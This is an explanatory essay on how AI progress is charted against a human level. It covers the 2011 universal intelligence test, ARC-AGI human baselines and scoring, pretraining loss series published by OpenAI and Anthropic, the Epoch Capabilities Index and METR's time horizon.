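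Both Q-learning and the people did worse when Good and Evil followed a more complex sequence, with complexity measured by how far a compression program could shrink the sequence. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the link may be weaker in people because they carry over what they have learned from one environment to the next, whereas Q-learning starts afresh each time. Q-learning had a different advantage, because the experimenters had tried 400 combinations of its settings, each for 1,000 sessions, and kept the best.

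With this test, the yearly chart would have shown machines reaching human level by 1989. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they took the result as a sign that the test wasn't general enough.

Legg and Veness gave one of the two explanations of what went wrong. They suspected that the environments had a simple random pattern structure, which suits algorithms better than people, and thought that small random networks departed significantly from universal intelligence. If they are right, the problem is mostly with these particular environments, and AIQ might avoid it.

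Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the weighting towards simple environments, which they argued fills a test with very simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction. People are good at building on what they already know and at dealing with others who react to them, but the test gave them no chance to do either. Good and Evil ignore the subject completely. AIQ has the same weighting, so if they are right, a person who took it might also tie with a lookup table. Only a human trial of AIQ could settle this. More time probably wouldn't have fixed the 2011 test, because Q-learning needs many moves to learn and would have gained from them too, while people already found some of the longer patterns very difficult.

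### IQ tests for machines

Another way to get a human line is to start with a test that psychologists have already given to many people. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published a program that could pass IQ tests. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite it as evidence that relatively simple programs can score well on these tests. A chart of IQ scores over time would therefore have shown a machine among the human scores in 2003, even though no program could hold a sensible conversation then.

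*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, explains why IQ scores don't apply to machines. IQ tests assume that the subject already has the knowledge and abilities of a typical adult, which is why psychologists need other versions for children. The score is also relative to a group of people, and machines have no species or typical specimen from which to form a comparable group.

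One can still give a language model a human IQ test and see where its score falls among people's. The result is meaningful in a narrow sense, since the model answered as many questions correctly as a person at that rank. But an IQ score is interesting mainly because it predicts how well a person will do on other mental tasks. It can do this because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, a pattern that may not hold for machines. Contamination can also inflate a model's score.

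Results on ARC-AGI, a series of three puzzle benchmarks, show how far a model's abilities can come apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third. The designers meant all three to be easy for people. (The third has a harsher scoring rule, which explains part of the drop.)

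### ARC-AGI and the average person

The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI. He argued in a 2019 paper that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, a program that becomes a brilliant Go player after millions of games has great skill, but that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test is therefore meant to measure AI against a human baseline.

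Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The subject works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as what an object is. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

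In an independent study, 1,729 online crowd-workers took ARC-AGI-1. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives their average score as 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each task, and 99% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of them. The human level on the evaluation tasks is therefore 64% if measured by the average worker and 99% if measured by the best answer from a group of ten.

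ARC-AGI-2 has a similar gap. Over 400 people took part in the trials, with nine or ten attempting each task. The foundation kept only the tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts, which is why it can say that people can solve 100% of the benchmark. Another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the average person's score as 60%.

Whether machines have already reached human level depends on which of these two lines is used. The best ARC-AGI-2 score in the foundation's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). During that year, the contest entries passed the average person's score, but they are still short of 100%. At that year's pace of 67 points, covering the 40 points between the two lines would take about seven months.

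### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible moves, but no instructions or stated goal. Of the 135 games, each with several levels, 110 are private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had said that the new scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

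The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the machine takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above human level. A machine that takes ten times as many moves as the baseline scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the machine doesn't finish scores zero.

Squaring makes the score very sensitive to the human baseline $h$, which changed soon after the launch. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation's report of 20 April defined it as the "upper median" of the players who completed the level. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 moves and the upper-median player needs 30. The same 60-move performance by a machine would score 11% under the March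 rule and 25% under the April rule.

The April baseline also excludes everyone who failed to finish a level, so the human standard gets more selective on harder levels, which carry the most weight. If all ten players complete an easy level, the baseline is the sixth fastest player. If only four or five complete a level, it's the third fastest, and if only two do, it's the second fastest.

Ten players also give only a rough estimate of the median. If ten people finish a level, a 95% interval for the true median runs roughly from the second-fastest time to the ninth-fastest. Much of this noise will average out over hundreds of levels, but the shift towards better players won't.

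At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100%. This figure describes what the panel of players could do between them. It can't be the average score of the people tested, because the foundation accepted a game if two of its ten players solved all of it, even if the other eight failed. A player who finished a level in twice the baseline number of moves would also get only 25% for it. The machine's score, however, is one system's average over all the games.

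### Time, pay and practice

To test people on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recruited members of the public, without selecting for any special ability, and brought them to a centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives a total of 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants for the released data. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and got one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30.

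Players earned $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they solved. Some apparently misread the incentive and rushed through as many easy games as they could, so the foundation excluded their sessions. Many others seem to have given up early, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit. A bigger bonus per game might have kept some of these players going, and some would presumably have succeeded.

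Practice also makes a large difference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that persistent players in an early preview of the benchmark got down to the theoretical minimum number of moves. The official baseline excludes the effect of practice by counting only first attempts. This fits Chollet's definition, since someone who has memorised the solution is no longer learning.

It's harder to give a machine a true first attempt. Although the private games are new to it, it may have been trained on similar ones. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, which would have made such training possible. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but did worse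 than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard numbering of the colours, which the prompt had never mentioned. This suggests that the model had been trained on such puzzles. The people on the panels had not prepared, so a fairer comparison might be a person who has spent a few weeks practising them.

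### Where the machines stood in late 2026

Every frontier model scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 in the April report. By December the best model scored 81.2% or 100%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
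| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The figures for the two July models come from The Decoder's reports, and those for the December models come from Faisal. The higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material when space ran out. Chollet accepted such settings if they were general-purpose and available to every customer, but he did not accept software built for the benchmark.

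In September ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defended keeping both columns. One column uses the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The second seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. A person who had to start again from written notes after every move would surely do worse.

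Tools can instead bias the comparison in the model's favor. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a harness that let it write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and planning programs. The human players didn't have a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. The proper comparison would be a person with a laptop and a week to program it, but nobody has tested that.

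With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. By this measure, machines passed the human level in September 2026, within six months of scoring almost nothing.

The models had not passed human level on cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses, so a panel of ten people cost less than the model. People also had a time limit, while the models had unlimited time between moves but had to stop a level after five times the human median number of moves. The move limit hardly affects the scores, because a model that needs five times as many moves as the baseline gets only 4% for the level.

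ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. The foundation says that its series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, so each version concentrates on things that people still do better. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it means every new test starts with people ahead. The 2011 test had the opposite bias, if Legg and Veness were right about its patterns, so neither kind of test gives a neutral human level.

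### A band instead of a line

Other benchmarks choose their people in different ways. *VISTA* (2026), a study of models in interactive visual worlds, compares them with people on four benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, it uses the official baseline, which corresponds to a fairly quick member of the San Francisco public. For GameWorld, two computer science graduate students each attempted all 170 tasks, and the human level is the score of the novice player. For AI GameStore, it's the median score of 106 people recruited online, with an average age of 39. For the mazes and line-tracing puzzles of Baby Vision, it's the average score of 16 adults with university degrees, which was 92.3%.

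The average person, experts, and the best performer can each be a sensible reference, depending on the question. The average person is the natural choice for claims about human-level intelligence in general. Experts are more relevant to whether a machine could replace them, and the best performer to whether a machine can do something no person can. A chart with one line marked "human" causes confusion when readers make their own assumptions about whose score it shows.

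A better chart would show human level as a band, from the average person to an expert or the best of a group. Machines would then cross it over a period instead of on a single date. For ARC-AGI-1, the crowd-workers' scores on the evaluation tasks would give a band from 64% to 99%. People and machines need to be tested on the same tasks, with the same scoring rule and the same limits on attempts and tools. Where conditions can't be matched exactly, as with memory, the chart can at least show the machine's scores under both conditions.

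Sampling error widens each edge further. Individual scores in the 2011 experiment had a standard deviation of 0.15, so testing 20 people estimates the average only to within about 0.07 of its true value. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take about 216 people. This is a modest expense for a benchmark that has to last for decades, because the tasks don't change and nobody needs to repeat the testing every year.

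Publishing each person's results, along with the details listed in the STREAM standard, would help a long-running chart because anyone could then redraw the human-level line at a different percentile. ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3 when it released its human dataset.

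## Text prediction as a single measure kept for years

Nobody has kept up a yearly series of AIQ scores, and ARC-AGI has gone through three versions since 2019. The closest thing to McCluskey's chart is a record of pretraining loss, a language model's average error in predicting text, which AI companies already used to track their own work. A computer can calculate the loss without judges, the test text can stay the same for years, and researchers can test old models alongside new ones. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a series of these measurements, starting with models from 2022 and 2023.

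### From predictions to a score

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At every point in a text, it gives each possible next token a probability. The loss depends only on $p_i$, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three tokens that turn out to be correct. The three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.03 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69, and a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.14.

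The loss rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong. If the model had given the third token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss would have been 1.80. A model minimizes its expected loss by giving each token a probability equal to how often that token follows.

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so likely tokens take up almost no room. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens fit into about 179 kilobytes, and at 0.76 they fit into about 137. (Unpacking the file requires the model itself, which is far bigger.)

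Some researchers treat text prediction as a measure of intelligence because simple patterns only improve a model's predictions up to a point. For example, a file of code might contain a function followed by a comment giving the function's output for some input. A model that has only learned which tokens tend to appear together can predict that a number comes next, but to put a high probability on the right number, it has to infer what the function does. AIXI formalizes the same idea by giving shorter programs more weight. But like the C-test, text prediction doesn't measure exploration or planning.

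### How well people predict text

The human measurements on this chart predate the machine ones. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a person to guess a hidden text one character at a time. The text used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The person guessed each character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 characters took more than five guesses.

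Shannon then replaced each character with the number of guesses it took. An identical twin of the subject could recover the text from those numbers by making the same guesses in the same order, so the numbers contain all the information in the text. Most of them are 1, which makes them easy to compress. Shannon estimated that, with 100 characters of context, English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, compared with 4.75 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. The range is wide because the number of guesses doesn't show how confident the subject was. A correct first guess counts as 1 whether the subject was 99% sure or 40% sure.

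Shannon wanted to measure English rather than people, and his range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is too wide to be much use as a human baseline. A token of ordinary English is about four characters long, so the range corresponds to a perplexity between about 5 and 37 per token.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with language models directly in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one game, people read part of a text from the web and guessed the next token. In another, they saw the real next token beside an alternative and gave the probability that each was the real one, which the researchers used to estimate human perplexity. People did worse in both games than even fairly small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The participants had little practice, and people don't normally think in tokens, so training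 would presumably have helped them. Still, the result makes sense because much of the loss comes from small choices, such as which synonym a writer prefers or where a comma goes. A model that has read billions of pages has seen far more of these choices than any person.

Machines passed untrained people at text prediction by 2020 at the latest. But GPT-3 Ada could not hold a sensible conversation for long, and nobody considered it a general intelligence. The comparison failed as a test of general intelligence in much the same way as the 2011 trial in which Q-learning tied with university staff and students, although this time the machine clearly won.

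### OpenAI's series

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of its training data. The series starts with GPT-3.5 because earlier models had seen too little code for their losses on it to indicate much about their general ability.

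The table gives some of the published values. The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pachocki links these numbers to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently. GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning written out step by step, which led to the reasoning models. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came with models below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

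The match between loss and ability came after the fact. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. In Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematical results but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused them, because everything about these models was improving over the same period. The model at 0.76 presumably also had better reinforcement learning than its predecessors. Separating the two would take an experiment that gave the same further training to base models with different losses. ("Base model" is the usual name for a model that has only been through pretraining.)

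The 2026 part of the curve is much steeper than the rest. OpenAI published losses for 13 models, and researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out the one unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

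The earlier line also averages over two quite different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3.

OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 fall to long-running research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the research. The philosopher Toby Ord, however, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Newer training data could also explain some of the fall. A model from 2022 had never seen programming libraries released in 2024, so if the snapshot is recent, newer models have an advantage unrelated to their design. Outsiders can't check any of these explanations because the code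 is private, which protects the test from contamination.

If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, OpenAI's released models will go from 0.761 to the 0.68 to 0.70 window in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, this would take roughly three to four years.

### The unknown floor

OpenAI's post lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their numbers hard to compare.
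- The loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

The unknown floor does the most damage to a yearly chart. No model can reach a loss of zero on real code, because a programmer's choice of a variable name or the wording of a comment is partly arbitrary. One can split the loss into two parts,

$$L = H + D,$$

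where $H$ is the true unpredictability of the text and $D$ is the avoidable error, the part that a better model could still remove. The published series gives $L$. Progress is a fall in $D$, and nobody can calculate $D$ without knowing $H$.

If $H$ is 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 cut the avoidable error by about a fifth, from 0.39 to 0.31. A step from 0.76 to 0.70 would look smaller on the chart but would cut the avoidable error by more than a third, from 0.16 to 0.10. If $H$ is 0.30 instead, the two steps cut the avoidable error by about 12% and 13%. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as it nears the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. On that view, a flattening curve could mean that progress is slowing, or only that the floor is close.

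The floor also rules out a straight line as a long-term forecast. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in late 2031, which is impossible, so the decline has to slow before then.

Shannon's experiment doesn't help find the lowest achievable prediction error. Its bounds cover English prose but not code. They also come from human guesses, and a machine may be able to predict text that people can't.

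### Tokenizers and comparisons between companies

Developers also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. This changes the loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. If each model's total loss on the file is 250 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the average is 1.00 nats per token for the first and 1.25 for the second, so the second appears 25% worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.36 bits per byte.

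So far there is one clean comparison between companies. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. The numbers are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, placing the model close to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called OpenAI's permission a special case and suggested that companies may have to report bits per byte in future.

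OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the numbers in OpenAI's own series may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 3% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.94 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, even though it is almost the same as GPT-4's score. The switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came well after it.

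### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies were arguing over Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan thinks this would work badly if loss were the only measure.

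*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts Claude 1's loss at 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 0.279 by February 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, is at 0.237, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.225. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Claude's numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean Claude predicts text better.

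Anthropic's curve has a similar shape to OpenAI's but bends less. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The size of the change depends on which models one counts. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, the loss fell about twice as fast as it had between 2023 and April 2026, but the strongest released model, Fable 5.2, accounts for only about half of that fall. A chart of the best program each year would need a rule about whether to include unreleased programs.

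### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection concerns reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and therefore has no effect on the pretraining loss. To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. These are the figures that 机器之心 gives for models from 2024 and 2025:

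| Model | Loss (company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. The later two, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, and the gain came from large-scale reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss. For comparison, Anthropic's unreleased November 2026 model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

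GPT-4.5 is a harder case for ranking models by loss. This larger model, which had little training in reasoning, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A chart of yearly loss would have shown GPT-4.5 as the best OpenAI model of early 2025 and o3 as a step backwards.

The mismatch continued after the loss began to fall again. In 机器之心's figures for 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than an unreleased model from August (0.243 against 0.238) but also a higher AECI (177.4 against 175.8). Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AECI rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, AECI rose by 2 points, although the loss fell three times as much. Converting loss into ability would therefore require a different ratio for almost every pair of models.

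Pachocki can answer part of this. OpenAI's post already acknowledges progress outside pretraining as a weakness and treats reinforcement learning as a way to draw out the base model's latent abilities. On this account, the loss measures a model's potential, and o1 and o3 were possible because GPT-4 had reached a loss at which step-by-step reasoning became productive. That is compatible with the table. It also means that potential can go unused for a long time, since GPT-4 was finished by early 2023 and o1 came out in late 2024.

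Faisal quotes Kaplan's own summary that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit. Three METR researchers have since suggested a way to make this more precise. Their hypothesis, as Techkoll describes it, is that models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from producing many tokens before they answer. The base model's loss reflects only the first. Composite indexes don't limit how much a model writes, so they reflect both, which could explain why they show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

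### What the loss tracks

Legg's 2010 talk had a chart for hardware but none for algorithms. Pretraining loss partly fills that gap, because it falls when a company uses either more computing power or better algorithms. Computing power alone has become a poor guide to a model's ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. 机器之心 adds that, according to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than bigger training runs, and loss now reflects a model's ability much better than total training computation does.

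Loss is therefore a good measure of progress in pretraining within one company, as long as the test text, the tokenizer and the training objective stay the same. The training objective could well change. Kaplan mentions that a developer can change a model's loss without making the finished product worse, either by adjusting the last stage of pretraining or by switching to a method that doesn't predict tokens in order.

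None of this gives a date for human-level AI, because nobody has published a human score on OpenAI's code, and it isn't clear whose score should count. An engineer who wrote part of the code would predict it far better than a programmer who had never seen it. If the 2022 result on web text carries over to code, most people would do worse than GPT-3.5, the first model in the series, and models would have passed human level on this test before the chart begins.

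Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 can't serve as the human line either, because it is an expectation about where new abilities will appear and isn't based on any measurement of people. Even with a reliable date for reaching 0.70, we wouldn't know what a model could do at that point, since two models with the same loss can differ widely in ability, as o3 and GPT-4o do. A human line requires a score that developers measure after all training is done, on tasks that people also do.

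## Long series made by joining many tests

Unlike pretraining loss, benchmarks can score finished models on tasks that people also do, but few benchmarks stay useful for long. Once models get nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the same happens with weak models, because a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. Models now improve so quickly that they soon pass through the range where a benchmark can tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, though the second model was much better. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test from 2019.

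Contamination can also cut a series short. So can revision, when designers fix faulty questions or release a harder version, as the ARC Prize Foundation has done twice with ARC-AGI. Each time, the line on the chart stops and a new one starts at a different level. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this limits forecasting, because nobody could extrapolate benchmark scores to the AI of 2027 before anyone had built benchmarks hard enough for it.

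Two projects have tried to combine many short series into one long one. Epoch AI statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it. METR, the non-profit that fitted the trend lines to OpenAI's losses, times people on each task and treats tasks that take longer as harder.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues give every model one number for its capability and every benchmark one number for its difficulty. The score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$ is

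$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise as models pass its level. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. When capability is one unit higher, it scores 73% on a benchmark with slope 1 and 88% on one with slope 2.

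Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Suppose both benchmarks have slope 1. Model X was tested only on the easy one and scored 73%, so it is one unit above the easy benchmark. Model Y was tested only on the hard one and scored 27%, so it is one unit below the hard benchmark. If a third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, the hard benchmark is two units above the easy one. X and Y are then equally capable, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

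Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

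The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public, regularly updated version. To make its scale easier to read, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer Bayesian fit, which gives each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The two fixed models have no uncertainty, and every other model's range is relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index.

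In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the record at 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani (2026). That is a small lead. On two benchmarks that Epoch uses as examples, one extra point raises a model's score by at most 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on the machine learning test WeirdML. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

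A single number predicts the scores that went into it with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Hardly any model does well on these, so nearly all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

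They also checked whether developers had inflated the results by training for particular tests or reporting selectively. They fitted the model separately to benchmarks that leading companies report and benchmarks that those companies don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's average rate of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. This check would miss any optimisation that raised scores on both groups.

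A long series also makes it possible to estimate progress in software. Ho and colleagues model capability as

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations used in training, $k$ is the gain from more computing power, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. Families of models that Meta trained by the same recipe at different sizes gave $k \approx 0.168$. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. But $k$ rests on three families of four models each, and the plausible range for the factor runs from 1 to 50.

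### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure in an easily understood unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

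METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The tasks in HCAST range from about a minute to roughly 30 hours, and those in RE-Bench all take about eight hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR doesn't count a collection of small jobs, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as one long task. Debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can count as one.

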